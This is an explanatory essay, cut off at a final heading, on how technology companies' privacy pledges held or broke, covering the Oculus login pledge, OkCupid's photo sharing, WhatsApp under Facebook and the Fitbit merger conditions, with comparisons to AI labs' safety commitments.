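# How Tech Companies' Privacy Promises Were Kept or Broken, and What That Suggests About AI Labs' Promises

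## What a company pledge is and why it may not last

A pledge is a technology company's public statement of what it will or will not do, such as a promise never to sell its customers' data, whether or not the law enforces it. Companies make pledges because people might otherwise keep their data to themselves or buy from somebody else. Most of the older pledges concern privacy, but since 2023 the companies that build the most capable AI models have added pledges about safety. Some companies have kept their pledges for years, while others have made a reversal, which means doing what the pledge ruled out or changing a policy to permit it.

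In 2014, Facebook announced that it would buy Oculus, a start-up that made virtual-reality headsets, for $2 billion. Supporters feared that a business built on advertising would tie the headset to its social network. Oculus's founder, Palmer Luckey, pledged on Reddit the same day that "you won't need to log into your Facebook account every time" you use the headset, as quoted in Road to VR's *Here's Where Facebook "Guaranteed" Users Would Never Need a Facebook Account*. The pledge held for six years. Then, in Meta's *A Single Way to Log Into Oculus and Unlock Social Features* (2020), the company (still called Facebook at the time) announced that every new user would need a Facebook account from October, and that support for the old Oculus accounts would end in January 2023. Before that date, the company dropped the Facebook requirement and introduced a separate Meta account (Meta, 2022).

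Why did this pledge give way when others have held? More generally, which features of a pledge go with its being kept?

### The parts of a pledge

Road to VR treated the 2020 announcement as a plain breach of the Oculus guarantee. The guarantee was loosely worded, since "every time", read strictly, would allow a headset that asks for a Facebook login once and remembers it, but hardly anyone read it that way. Luckey had also told users that Oculus was "not going to track you, flash ads at you, or do anything invasive". By 2020 Facebook was using headset activity to choose the ads it showed people elsewhere. It said only that it did not "currently" show ads inside the headset, which left it free to do so later.

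When a founder makes a promise on a forum, it isn't obvious that he is speaking for the company. Luckey later said that Facebook had approved the promises "in that moment and on an ongoing basis", according to UploadVR's *Palmer Luckey 'Really Believed' Oculus Wouldn't Ever Require Facebook Sign-In*. Buyers also differ in how far they can rely on a pledge. Someone who bought a headset in 2016 because of the guarantee had a stronger complaint than someone who bought one after the announcement. Facebook's plan made roughly this distinction by giving existing users two more years.

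The remaining parts of a pledge are who can change it, who can check it and who can punish the company for breaking it. Facebook could change this pledge on its own by updating its terms and notifying users. Many policies contain an amendment clause, which lets the company change the policy by itself, and a pledge inside such a policy is only as firm as that clause allows. Anyone could check the login promise by switching on a headset, but people outside the company could not easily check the promise about tracking. Luckey's guarantee also named no one who could hold Facebook to it, so it did not look like a binding commitment, meaning a pledge that a regulator, court or contract partner can enforce against the company. In the United States, the usual legal tool is the deception rule, the ban on misleading consumers in Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act. The Federal Trade Commission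 (FTC) uses it against companies that break their stated policies.

The same parts matter when the pledge is about AI. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance arrangements, rates poorly the voluntary commitments that leading labs made at the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul, partly because labs revise them unilaterally and do not have to justify safety decisions before any forum. The law now backs some of the labs' safety frameworks, which are their published policies on assessing and limiting severe risks.

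### Four ways to break one

Facebook broke the Oculus pledge by openly revising it. The company announced a new rule, gave a date and explained what would happen to existing accounts, so users who disliked the rule at least knew about it.

A company can also keep the words of a pledge and change what they mean. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that a party that wants to retreat from a commitment needs an excuse, and that the best one is a reinterpretation persuasive enough to convince the other side. Vague terms make this easy. If Facebook had asked for a login only at set-up, it could have argued that "every time" was still true.

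Silently breaking a pledge is harder on users, because the text stays the same and even a careful reader can be falsely reassured. The dating service OkCupid is a well-documented example, though the details here are allegations from a case the company settled. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), the chief executive of Clarifai, an image-recognition company, emailed one of OkCupid's founders in September 2014 to ask for large sets of user photos. Each of the founders had invested in Clarifai. OkCupid gave it access to nearly three million photos, along with demographic and location data, without charging or restricting their use. OkCupid's privacy policy at the time allowed sharing with service providers, business partners and sister companies, in response to legal demands, or after users had had a chance to opt out. None of these applied to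 Clarifai. When the New York Times was preparing a story, executives drafted a statement denying that OkCupid had helped Clarifai, and OkCupid told worried users the same.

Finally, a pledge may not survive the company's transfer to an owner who never made it. The standard analysis comes from work on corporate takeovers. In *Breach of Trust in Hostile Takeovers*, Shleifer and Summers (1988) considered promises that no contract records, such as a job for life for a loyal employee. They argued that shareholders gain from appointing managers who will honour such promises, since workers and suppliers then invest time and money in the firm. When some of the promises later become expensive, the old managers still feel bound by them but a bidder does not, so shareholders can save money by replacing the managers. Users who hand over data because they trust a founder's word are in much the same position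 as those workers. The best-known case is WhatsApp, the messaging service that Facebook also bought in 2014.

Reversals do not always fit a single category. If Luckey is right, Facebook itself had approved the Oculus promise. But by 2019 the last of Oculus's founders had left, and executives Facebook had appointed were running the business.

### Why a sincere promise can fail

A company can break a pledge that it made sincerely. Luckey told users in 2020 that he had "really believed" the guarantee would last, and there is no particular reason to doubt him. Economists call the underlying problem time inconsistency, in which the plan that is best today is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out.

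*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) is the classic treatment of this problem, and it uses the example of a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody built houses there, so it says that it will build no dams or levees. If people believed this, they would stay away. But they can see that once the houses are standing, the government's best course will be to protect them. So they build the houses, and the army's engineers then build the levees. Patents raise the same problem. A government that wants inventions does well to promise inventors a monopoly, but once an invention exists, society would gain from letting everyone copy it.

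In Kydland and Prescott's two-period model, whoever decides in the second period takes the first period's choices as given, and so ignores how expectations about the second-period decision shaped those choices. Because of this, the plan as a whole turns out worse than it could have been, even though the decision is the best one available at that moment. The problem arises even when the government is well-meaning and well-informed.

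A privacy pledge resembles the patent. Before people sign up, the promise helps the company win their data and their business. Ten years later, the company already has the data, and the promise is mostly a burden. The people in the model foresee the reversal and act accordingly, but users may not. Some did in 2014, when they downvoted Luckey's assurances on Reddit, and Luckey conceded six years later that they had been right.

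A company can make its pledge more believable by giving up some of its freedom to choose again later. Schelling pointed out that companies have a legal "right" to be sued. Nobody lends money to a borrower who cannot be taken to court, so this right lets a company make promises that others will believe. A company can also put up something of value that it loses if the relationship breaks down. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, called these "hostages" and treated such commitments as reciprocal acts that safeguard a relationship. All these devices have limits. *Conditional Recall* (2025), a paper on commitment devices, sums up the standard findings that contracts leave things out and cost money to enforce, while reputation works only with accurate monitoring and patient players.

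### When breaking a pledge pays

The considerations so far fit into a rough inequality. A company gains by breaking a pledge when

**gain > (chance of being caught and punished × penalty) + lost trust + cost of the change**

In a hypothetical case, a company makes a privacy pledge when breaking it would bring in $20 million. Breaking it would also carry a 10% chance of a $200 million penalty, which averages out to $20 million. The company would lose another $30 million from users leaving and spend $10 million rewriting its software and terms. The total expected cost is $60 million, so the company has a financial reason to keep its pledge. Some years later, a new use for the data raises the gain from breaking the pledge to $100 million. If the costs are unchanged, the company can now expect to come out $40 million ahead by breaking it.

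Each of the usual safeguards affects one term. Every row in the table below starts from the later situation and changes a single number.

| Safeguard | What changes | Gain | Cost of breaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | $100m | $60m |
| Law | Penalty rises from $200m to $700m | $100m | $110m |
| Outside audit | Chance of punishment rises from 10% to 40% | $100m | $120m |
| Technical limit | Cost of the change rises from $10m to $60m | $100m | $110m |
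| Charter | Directors count the gain at half its value | $50m | $60m |

The technical limit might be end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message. The company would then have to rebuild its product before it could exploit what people write. Schelling gave a blunter example, in which two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to make it useless. The charter row describes the weakest limit. In a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose, directors must weigh that purpose against shareholders' interests, but they decide how much it counts against a profitable breach of the pledge.

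A large fine does little to deter a company that is unlikely to be punished. With a 1% chance of punishment, even the $700 million penalty adds only $7 million to the expected cost of breaking the pledge. In the United States, the FTC can seek fines when a company violates an earlier settlement or breaks certain specific statutes, as the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) explained to Congress in 2019. It generally cannot seek them for a first breach of the deception rule, and some of the people GAO consulted wanted that changed. A consent order, the kind of settlement that binds a company for years, therefore mainly lets the FTC seek fines for a second offence.

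The OkCupid case shows how slow and light the enforcement of a privacy promise can be. The FTC said OkCupid shared three million user photos with a facial recognition firm. The transfer took place in 2014, the press exposed it in 2019, and the FTC settled in March 2026 (ID Tech Wire, 2026). The settlement permanently bars OkCupid and its affiliate Match from misrepresenting how they handle personal data, but it includes no financial penalty, according to PetaPixel's *FTC Says OkCupid Shared Three Million User Photos with Facial Recognition Firm* (2026). It also does not require a compliance programme or a notice to users, unlike many earlier privacy settlements, according to the law firm Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026).

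A company may keep a pledge that the law does not enforce because breaking it would lose customers' trust. Schelling thought many agreements hold only because each side values future dealings more than the immediate gain from cheating. But losing trust deters a company only if its customers can leave. FTC staff warned in 2024 that features of digital markets can make it hard to switch services, so users may have no recourse if a company attracts them with a privacy promise and then abandons it. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) makes a similar point with a formal model. Where outsiders have weak audit rights and customers cannot easily switch, the model predicts partial compliance, in which work on the visible part of a commitment can crowd out work that nobody sees.

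The inequality is crude. It counts the full loss of trust, which suits an open revision, but a silent breach damages trust only if somebody finds out. It also treats a company as one person, whereas at OkCupid the founders stood to gain through their own investments while the company carried the risk. People also keep promises without calculating whether they will benefit. Shleifer and Summers rejected the view that reputation is the only reason to trust a manager, and noted that most American companies with traditional pension plans raised payments after the inflation of the late 1970s although no contract obliged them to. Some managers are simply honest, so their companies' promises may be less secure after they leave.

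Three events therefore deserve particular attention. A sale can transfer the data to a buyer for whom it is worth more, and can remove the people who made the pledge. A new business model directly raises the gain from breaking the pledge. AI has done this across the industry, since companies that build it want ever more data and, as FTC staff observed, may find that their own users are the readiest source. New leadership may leave that gain unchanged but remove the person who felt bound by the pledge. Oculus went through a sale and a change of leadership, and its new owner relied on advertising for revenue.

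### Famous cases are a biased sample

Most of the cases people remember are failures. Reporters rarely write about a company that keeps its privacy policy for fifteen years, so a collection of well-known pledges will overstate how often pledges fail. Twenty notorious reversals could come from forty pledges or from forty thousand. Such a collection also leaves out failures, because pledges that were broken silently become known only when somebody uncovers them, which took about five years at OkCupid.

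Research on takeovers ran into the same difficulty. Shleifer and Summers based much of their argument on dramatic cases such as Carl Icahn's purchase of the airline TWA. Yet they also cited a study of several hundred acquisitions of small Michigan companies, in which employment and wages rose after the sale. They replied, fairly, that those deals were friendly and their theory concerned hostile ones, but a reader who knew only about TWA would have had the wrong idea of what usually happens when a company changes hands. To find out how often companies keep their promises, one has to start from a full list of promises and check each of them, as *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) did for 16 AI companies. Individual cases are better for showing how a company came to break a pledge, or what stopped one that had strong reasons to.

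## Sale of the company: WhatsApp under Facebook

In February 2014, Facebook agreed to buy WhatsApp for $19 billion, a price that eventually reached $22 billion. The messaging service had about 450 million users. Facebook earned almost all its money from advertising, while WhatsApp's founders had spent years explaining why WhatsApp carried no ads. Both companies promised that the sale would change nothing for users. Two and a half years later, WhatsApp announced that it would share users' phone numbers with Facebook.

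### The promises

Jan Koum and Brian Acton launched WhatsApp in 2009 after quitting Yahoo. They charged users a dollar a year after a free first year, and Koum kept a note from Acton taped to his desk that read "No Ads! No Games! No Gimmicks!", according to *WhatsApp introduces ads, fulfilling a plan its cofounders hated* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

In November 2009 Koum wrote on WhatsApp's blog that "we will not ever sell your personal information to anyone". In June 2012 he described how companies that sell advertising put their engineers to work mining personal data. At WhatsApp, he wrote, "Your data isn't even in the picture." At the end of that post, he gave his usual answer to people who asked why the app cost money: "Have you considered the alternative?" (reprinted in Gruber, 2025).

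WhatsApp's privacy policy of July 2012 was drier and more exact. The company promised to get people's consent before using their phone numbers to send them marketing messages, and before selling or sharing the numbers with "third-party companies" for marketing. It also said that it did not collect location data or keep messages after delivering them.

On the day of the sale, Koum told users that "nothing" would change for them. WhatsApp would stay autonomous, and they could count on "absolutely no ads interrupting your communication". Five days later, newspapers quoted Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, as saying that the company was "absolutely not going to change plans around WhatsApp" or the way it used people's data. Many users were unconvinced, so Koum wrote again in March. In WhatsApp's *Setting the record straight*, he recalled growing up in the Soviet Union, where his mother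 would not discuss certain things on the phone, and assured readers, "Our principles will not change."

These pledges were much firmer than the one Oculus's founder made on Reddit. The heads of both companies made them publicly, and the most specific ones were in a privacy policy, a kind of document the FTC enforces. But a promise never to sell users' data does not rule out selling the company that holds it. In his March post, Koum listed things WhatsApp did not know about its users, such as their birthdays, home addresses and searches, and added only that "we really have no plans to change that". He left out phone numbers, which every user had to supply.

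### The FTC's letter

In March 2014 two campaign groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the Center for Digital Democracy, asked the FTC to block the purchase unless it came with safeguards for users' data. The FTC let the deal proceed, but on 10 April Jessica Rich, the director of its Bureau of Consumer Protection, wrote to both companies that WhatsApp "must continue to honor these promises" whoever owned it.

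Rich reasoned that hundreds of millions of people had given WhatsApp their information on the understanding that it would keep its privacy promises, and that a change of owner did not cancel those promises. If either company broke them, it could violate the deception rule and Facebook's existing consent order with the FTC, which carried penalties of up to $16,000 per violation.

Rich treated old and new data differently. If the companies wanted to use data WhatsApp had already collected, and the new use clashed with its earlier promises, they would first need users' "affirmative consent", meaning that people had to opt in. For data collected after a policy change, the FTC's notice about the letter mentions only a recommendation that the companies let users opt out. Rich's letter offered an even weaker alternative, which was to make clear to users that they could stop using WhatsApp.

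### What changed in August 2016

On 25 August 2016, WhatsApp announced the first update to its terms and privacy policy in four years. Under the new policy, WhatsApp would give Facebook each user's verified phone number and the time they last used the app. Facebook could then match the number to a Facebook account and use the link to suggest friends and choose advertisements. As an example, WhatsApp said a user might see an ad from a company they already dealt with instead of one they had never heard of.

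Existing users could refuse part of this. When the app asked them to accept the new terms, they could open a second screen and untick a box that was ticked by default. Users who tapped "Agree" without doing this had 30 days to untick the same box in their settings. Refusing stopped Facebook from using their account information for advertising and product suggestions, but Facebook and its other companies would still receive the information for purposes such as fighting spam and studying how people used the services. Anyone who wanted none of their data to go to Facebook had to leave WhatsApp.

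WhatsApp defended the change by saying that it had told everyone about it and that the important things had stayed private. By then it had introduced end-to-end encryption, so neither it nor Facebook could read people's messages. It also said it would not post anyone's phone number on Facebook or give numbers to advertisers. All of this was consistent with what it had announced, and far better than OkCupid's secret transfer of photos. But the 2014 promises had covered how WhatsApp used people's data, which included their phone numbers as well as their messages.

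Acton later told Forbes how the company arrived at these terms, and Boing Boing's *Whatsapp founder* (2018) quotes his account at length. Facebook wanted "broader rights" to WhatsApp's data, and the founders resisted. They compromised by keeping a clause in the terms about having no ads in WhatsApp, while letting Facebook link the accounts and use them to target ads on its own site. In agreeing to this, the founders gave up much of their promise about users' data.

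### The complaint and what came of it

Four days after the announcement, EPIC and the Center for Digital Democracy went back to the FTC with a new filing, *Complaint, Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2016), which compared the companies' old statements with the new terms. The groups argued that over a billion people had supplied their numbers believing that WhatsApp would not use them for marketing, and that the companies now planned to use them that way without asking people to opt in. They called the plan deceptive because reasonable users had relied on the promise, and unfair because it applied a new policy to data already collected. They also pointed out that the notice on users' screens, as shown in WhatsApp's own image of it, did not mention the transfer to Facebook. They asked the FTC to investigate and to stop the plan.

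The FTC replied within two days that its staff would "carefully review" the complaint, according to EPIC's *In re: WhatsApp*, a running record of the case. More than a dozen other consumer groups then supported the complaint. In September the FTC answered them by restating its staff's position that companies need opt-in consent before making material changes to old promises. The complainants had argued the same thing, but no order followed. In March 2018 EPIC wrote that it had twice urged the agency to block the transfer and that the agency had failed to act. EPIC is not a neutral judge of its own complaint, but its record shows no FTC ruling on the question.

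Rich's letter did not prevent the change, mainly because it was a warning and not an order. In a footnote on the first page, Rich explained that the letter gave her own views and not necessarily those of the Commission or any commissioner. The Commission would have had to bring a case and win it to turn the letter into a binding commitment. EPIC could complain, but it could not bring that case itself.

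Facebook could also have defended itself. For data created after August 2016, such as the time a person last opened the app, an opt-out was roughly what Rich had recommended. The phone numbers were harder to defend, since WhatsApp had collected them under the old promise. The company might have argued that tapping "Agree" counted as affirmative consent, that Facebook, as WhatsApp's owner, was not a "third-party" company, or that choosing which ads people saw on Facebook was different from sending them marketing messages. None of these arguments is very convincing. Rich had read the old policy more broadly, as a promise not to use people's information for advertising at all, and a box that the company ticked in advance is hard to call an affirmative choice by the user. But Facebook would have needed a winning argument only if someone had taken it to court.

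If a court had counted each affected user as one violation, the penalty for a million users could have reached $16 billion. But Facebook may have judged, correctly as it turned out, that it was very unlikely to have to pay.

The FTC could also watch what happened after the purchase through Facebook's consent order, which required an outside assessment of the company's privacy programme every two years. Emails that EPIC obtained in 2018 show that FTC officials complained that the 2015 assessment, by the accounting firm PwC, had not shown whether or how Facebook had dealt with the effect of its acquisitions. They raised similar concerns about the 2017 assessment.

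### Europe and India in 2016 and 2017

The same promises and new terms had a different result in Europe. In September 2016, a German data protection commissioner ordered Facebook to stop collecting WhatsApp users' data and to delete what it had. Facebook challenged the order in court and lost the following April, when the judges found that it had neither a legal basis for the transfer nor effective consent. Facebook stopped using British users' data for advertising in November 2016, at least temporarily, after the UK's Information Commissioner questioned whether their consent was valid. In December 2017, France's regulator gave WhatsApp a month to stop the transfers. Forbes reported in September 2018 that Facebook was linking accounts elsewhere but "not yet in Europe".

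European law requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data, whatever it has said in the past, so these regulators did not need to show that anybody had broken a promise. Europeans would have had much the same protection if Koum had never made the pledge in his blog post, whereas Americans depended far more on that pledge.

The High Court in Delhi came closest to enforcing the distinction in Rich's letter between old and new data. In September 2016 it ordered WhatsApp not to give Facebook any data collected before the 25th of that month, and to delete the data of users who had opted out by then. WhatsApp could still share data collected later. The order gave Indian users an enforceable version of a limit that the FTC had only described to Americans.

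The first large fine came from the European Commission, for misleading information Facebook gave it when seeking approval for the purchase in 2014. Facebook stated, both in the notification form and in reply to a question, that it could not reliably match WhatsApp accounts to Facebook accounts automatically. The Commission reexamined this claim because of the 2016 terms. In *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (2017), it reported that such matching had already been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known it. Forbes described two methods, one that matched phone numbers and another that used a string of numbers identifying each handset.

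The Commission fined Facebook under the EU Merger Regulation, which allows fines of up to 1% of a company's turnover for intentionally or negligently giving incorrect or misleading information. It called Facebook's conduct "at least negligent" and took the company's cooperation into account when setting the fine. Facebook acknowledged the infringement but said its errors were "not intentional", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

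The fine did not undo the purchase, because the Commission had concluded in 2014 that the deal would be acceptable even if Facebook could match the accounts. The Commission also stated that the fine was unrelated to privacy or consumer protection. Margrethe Vestager, the commissioner in charge, had said in 2016 that keeping the data separate was part of the decision to approve the merger but "wasn't the decisive factor". Because the Commission had not made separation a formal condition of the merger, it had no promise to enforce and could only punish Facebook for describing its technology wrongly.

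### The founders leave

Acton left in 2017, about a year before the last of his Facebook shares were due, which cost him $850 million. Koum left in 2018. CBS News' *WhatsApp co-founder* reported that Acton told Forbes in September 2018, "I sold my users' privacy to a larger benefit ..."

By Acton's account, the quarrel was about money. Zuckerberg had promised the founders "zero pressure" to earn revenue for five years, according to Sophos News' *WhatsApp cofounder* (2018). Acton proposed giving people a large number of free messages and then charging perhaps a tenth of a penny for each additional one. According to BGR's *WhatsApp Cofounder Acknowledges 'I Am A Sellout'*, Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, told him that this would not scale, and he replied that she meant it would not make as much money. He also recalled that Zuckerberg regarded WhatsApp as "a product group",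 like Instagram, despite the talk of autonomy.

David Marcus, who had run Facebook's own messaging service, answered Acton the same day in a post that Business Insider printed in full. Marcus was still a Facebook executive but wrote that nobody had asked him to respond. He wrote that Zuckerberg had protected WhatsApp "for a very long period of time" while businesses were asking to reach its users. Marcus said Acton had argued for charging businesses to send messages, then stalled when he was given the chance to build that feature. He also pointed out that WhatsApp introduced encryption worldwide after the sale, with Zuckerberg's full support.

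Both men say that Facebook put off earning money from WhatsApp for some years and then wanted to start, and they disagree mainly about who was being unreasonable. The accounts of encryption conflict more sharply. Press reports in 2018 said Koum was leaving partly over attempts to weaken it, while Marcus said that the only objections to it he heard inside Facebook were about safety and that Zuckerberg overruled them. WhatsApp kept its encryption, which supports Marcus at least on the outcome.

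In Shleifer and Summers's theory of takeovers, promises break once the old managers have gone. That doesn't fit WhatsApp's 2016 change of terms well, because both founders were still there. Staying let them bargain over the change, but they couldn't stop it. The theory fits advertising better. In August 2018, the month Koum left, Facebook announced that ads would come to WhatsApp the following year.

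Refusing to sell might have protected WhatsApp's users, but Acton told an audience at Stanford in 2019 that he had not really had that option, according to Trusted Reviews. Even if that is true, a seller who cannot refuse an offer can still ask for terms. Users had no contract that they could enforce against Facebook.

### The 2021 terms and two more fines

In January 2021 WhatsApp announced another revision of its policy. The revision appeared to require users to share extensive data with Facebook, and this time they had to accept it by a deadline or lose access to the app. WhatsApp argued that the change affected only communication with businesses. Many users did not believe this or did not wait to find out whether it was true, and switched to rival services such as Signal and Telegram.

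WhatsApp first postponed the deadline to 15 May. Members of the US Congress wrote to Zuckerberg that he was offering users a "false choice" between sharing their metadata (information about who uses the service and how) and leaving. At the end of May the company dropped its threat to restrict the accounts of people who had not accepted the new terms, but it kept the terms. Losing users thus led WhatsApp to make a concession, which the complaints to the FTC had not done, but only on how hard it could push people to agree.

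In September 2021, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises Facebook (now Meta) for the whole EU, fined WhatsApp €225 million for breaking the transparency rules of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. WhatsApp had failed to explain properly what it did with people's data, including how it shared data with other Facebook companies. The Irish regulator had proposed at most €50 million, but its counterparts in other countries objected, and the European Data Protection Board, where they settle such disputes, made it raise the fine. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, noted that even the larger fine was only 0.08% of Facebook's turnover, when the law allows up to 4%.

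Five years later, the case is still open. WhatsApp tried to have the board's decision annulled, but a lower EU court refused to hear the case because the decision was addressed to the Irish regulator, not WhatsApp. In February 2026 the EU's Court of Justice overturned that ruling and sent the case back for the lower court to decide on the merits (*WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board*, 2026). The merits include whether WhatsApp broke the GDPR at all, according to The Irish Times' *WhatsApp wins right to challenge €225m Irish privacy fine* (2026).

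Irish fines of this kind become payable only after a court confirms them. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the regulator had fined companies about €4.5 billion and collected barely €20 million, so it cannot have collected WhatsApp's €225 million. In November, The Irish Times' *Meta's Irish arm sets aside €4bn to deal with data breach fines* (2026) reported that Meta's Irish arm has set aside €4 billion for data fines, so Meta seems to expect to pay something eventually.

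In November 2024 the Competition Commission of India fined Meta 2.13 billion rupees, about $25 million, over WhatsApp's 2021 terms. It found that WhatsApp had abused its dominant position by making people accept wider data sharing to keep using the app. It also banned WhatsApp for five years from sharing user data with other Meta companies for advertising. An appeal tribunal upheld the fine a year later but lifted the ban. Meta and WhatsApp then took the case to India's Supreme Court, which was hearing it in February 2026.

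| Fine | Legal ground | Amount | Share of $22bn price | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, 2017 | Misleading information in a merger review | €110m ($122m) | 0.6% | Facebook had acknowledged the infringement |
| Ireland, 2021 | Poor explanation of data use | €225m ($266m) | 1.2% | Challenge back before the lower EU court |
| India, 2024 | Abuse of a dominant position | ₹2.13bn ($25m) | 0.1% | Before the Supreme Court in February |

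The three fines total about $413 million, less than 2% of what Facebook paid for WhatsApp. Acton alone gave up twice the amount of the fines by leaving early. The purchase price is only a rough comparison, because it covers everything Facebook hoped to gain from WhatsApp, not just the data. Even so, fines of this size, imposed one to eight years after the 2016 change, could hardly have altered the decision to make it. None of them was for breaking the 2014 promises. The orders that stopped data transfers probably mattered more to Facebook, since they took away part of the gain.

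### Advertising arrives

Facebook planned to put ads in WhatsApp in 2019 but did not, and it dropped the plan in January 2020. Meta introduced ads in June 2025, placing them among the disappearing photos and videos that users post in the Updates tab, which 1.5 billion people use every day. Businesses can also pay to promote their channels.

A Meta spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the company had been discussing ads for years, that the new ones would not interrupt anyone's chats, and that "nothing changes" for people who only message friends and family. Whether by design or not, this closely fits the wording of Koum's 2014 promise of no ads "interrupting your communication", since an ad in a separate tab arguably doesn't interrupt it. This is the kind of reinterpretation Schelling had in mind. But few people in 2014 would have read the promise so narrowly. Jim Goetz of Sequoia Capital,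 an investment firm, wrote that year that Facebook had assured the founders it would keep WhatsApp free of ads. Acton had already complained in 2018 that putting ads in this part of the app would break a social compact with its users.

The promise about ads nevertheless outlasted the promise about data by almost nine years. The founders fought harder for it, and Facebook could use WhatsApp's data to sell advertising elsewhere without putting ads in the app. It was also much easier to check, because over a billion people would have noticed an ad in WhatsApp on the day it appeared, whereas WhatsApp could pass phone numbers to Facebook without anyone outside the companies seeing it.

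## A pledge made a condition of the merger: Fitbit under Google

In November 2019 Google agreed to buy Fitbit, which makes fitness trackers and smartwatches, for $2.1 billion. Fitbit's devices record their owners' heart rate, sleep and exercise, and Google earns most of its money from advertising, so the purchase raised much the same worry as Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp. Google promised from the start not to use Fitbit's health data for its ads. It repeated the promise in a 2020 blog post, *An update on Fitbit*, and wrote that the deal was "about devices, not data".

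The European Commission made keeping Fitbit's data separate a condition of Google's merger with Fitbit, which turned Google's pledge into a binding commitment. The Commission had set no such condition when Facebook bought WhatsApp.

### Why the Commission wanted more than a promise

In July 2020 Google offered the Commission a formal version of its pledge and also promised to store the health data apart from its other data (The Star, *EU regulators seek feedback on Google's Fitbit data pledge*, 2020). Three weeks later the Commission opened an in-depth investigation anyway. *Google faces EU antitrust probe over the data implications* (Meyer, 2020) explains the concern that Fitbit's data could further strengthen Google's position, since Google already led online advertising in Europe and had 94% of the search market.

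Google replied that it had publicly promised not to use the data this way, and that it did not use data from its own fitness app, Google Fit, for ads either. In a footnote to its decision, *Case M.9660* (2020), the European Commission answered that Google's past restraint did not mean it would hold back in future, and that "a public pledge does not give rise to any legal obligation". The Commission added that companies it had consulted had pointed to earlier acquisitions, such as the AI lab DeepMind, after which Google's behaviour had not matched its statements.

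Google improved its offer several times after competitors and others commented on it, and the Commission approved the purchase on 17 December 2020. The last changes gave users a choice over some other uses of their data, allowed the Commission to extend the ban on advertising use, and let an outside monitor examine how Google produces its access records.

### What Google has to do

The central condition bans Google from using two kinds of data "in or for Google Ads". The first is any measurement of a user's body, fitness, nutrition or wellness, whether a sensor records it or the user types it into the app. The second is location data from exercise tracking, such as the route of a run. The ban also covers conclusions Google draws from the data and any advertising service it may launch later. Google cannot send the data to another company and receive it back for use in ads.

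Google must also keep the data in a separate store that its advertising systems cannot reach. Before an employee can open the store, Google has to record the person's name and role, the reason for access, and confirmation that they do not report to anyone in advertising. A Google service needs similar approval to get the data, with a plan for where it will keep the data and when it will delete it. Google logs which employees and services gain access. Google therefore had to build a system that an outsider could inspect, whereas in 2014 WhatsApp's users had only the two companies' word that their phone numbers would stay with WhatsApp.

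Other Google services, such as Search, Maps and YouTube, may use the data only if the user allows it. Google's original pledge covered only advertising, so this condition gave European users a new protection. But it has a wide exception for any service whose main purpose is health, fitness or healthcare.

Two further conditions protect competitors. Google must keep giving other companies' health apps free access to Fitbit data, with the user's consent, and it must not make rival watches work worse with Android phones.

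All these conditions last ten years, until December 2030. During the final year the Commission can extend the advertising ban and the separate store by up to another ten years, if it can justify the extension. It cannot extend the user's choice over other services, which will lapse in 2030 unless Google keeps it voluntarily or another law requires it. Some of those consulted wanted the advertising ban to be permanent, but the Commission thought that disproportionate in such a fast-changing industry.

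Google also can't change the conditions on its own, as it could with an ordinary privacy policy. To change one, it must show the Commission good cause, and the Commission can agree only in exceptional circumstances and after receiving a report from the monitor.

If Google broke the advertising ban, the Commission's approval of the merger would no longer apply. Google could also face a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, compared with the 1% limit that applied when Facebook gave misleading information about WhatsApp. Based on the 2020 revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet, the maximum fine would have been about $18 billion, almost nine times what Google paid for Fitbit.

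### How the monitoring trustee works

A monitoring trustee is an outside body that checks whether a company is keeping the conditions of its merger. Google had to propose candidates and pay the trustee. The European Commission could reject the candidates, and after a second round of rejections it would have chosen the trustee itself. The Commission approved the London branch of ING Bank on 13 January 2021, according to its *Monitoring Trustee in Case M.9660*, and Google completed its purchase of Fitbit the same month.

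ING, the trustee, is a bank, but the conditions required it to appoint a technical expert at Google's expense. It chose a firm called Sentinel, which announced the appointment that June (Sentinel, 2021). The trustee can demand access to any of Google's records, staff, premises or technical information that it reasonably needs, except for legally privileged documents.

Every six months the trustee compares the access logs with the approvals. Everyone in the logs should have an approval on file, and every approval should give a reason unrelated to advertising. Because this check would miss any unlogged access, the trustee may also examine how Google generates the logs. The trustee then reports to the Commission. If it has reasonable grounds to conclude that Google has broken a condition, it must tell the Commission promptly, without waiting for the next report.

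Agustín Reyna, legal director of the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), told the Robotics Law Journal (2021) that he was sceptical a trustee could ensure compliance when separating the data was so complex. Google also pays the trustee, which is uncomfortable. But it cannot replace the trustee without the Commission's approval, so ING's position is more secure than that of a privately hired auditor.

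The larger problem for the public is that the trustee's reports are secret. The trustee sends them to the Commission, gives Google a non-confidential copy, and may share them with Ireland's Data Protection Commission, but the conditions don't require anyone to publish them. The Commission should have received about eleven reports by now, and none appears to be public. The Commission has not announced any breach, but people outside the process do not know whether Google has complied throughout or has quietly fixed problems the trustee found. One of the trustee's tasks is to propose such fixes.

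Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has been somewhat more open in a similar case, in which Google made commitments to it about replacing tracking cookies in the Chrome browser. The CMA approved ING as trustee there too (CMA, 2022). On its case page, *Investigation into Google's 'Privacy Sandbox' browser changes*, it published Google's progress reports in full and noted when it had received the trustee's assessment. The Commission could do at least this much for Fitbit without revealing business secrets.

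### What the conditions leave out

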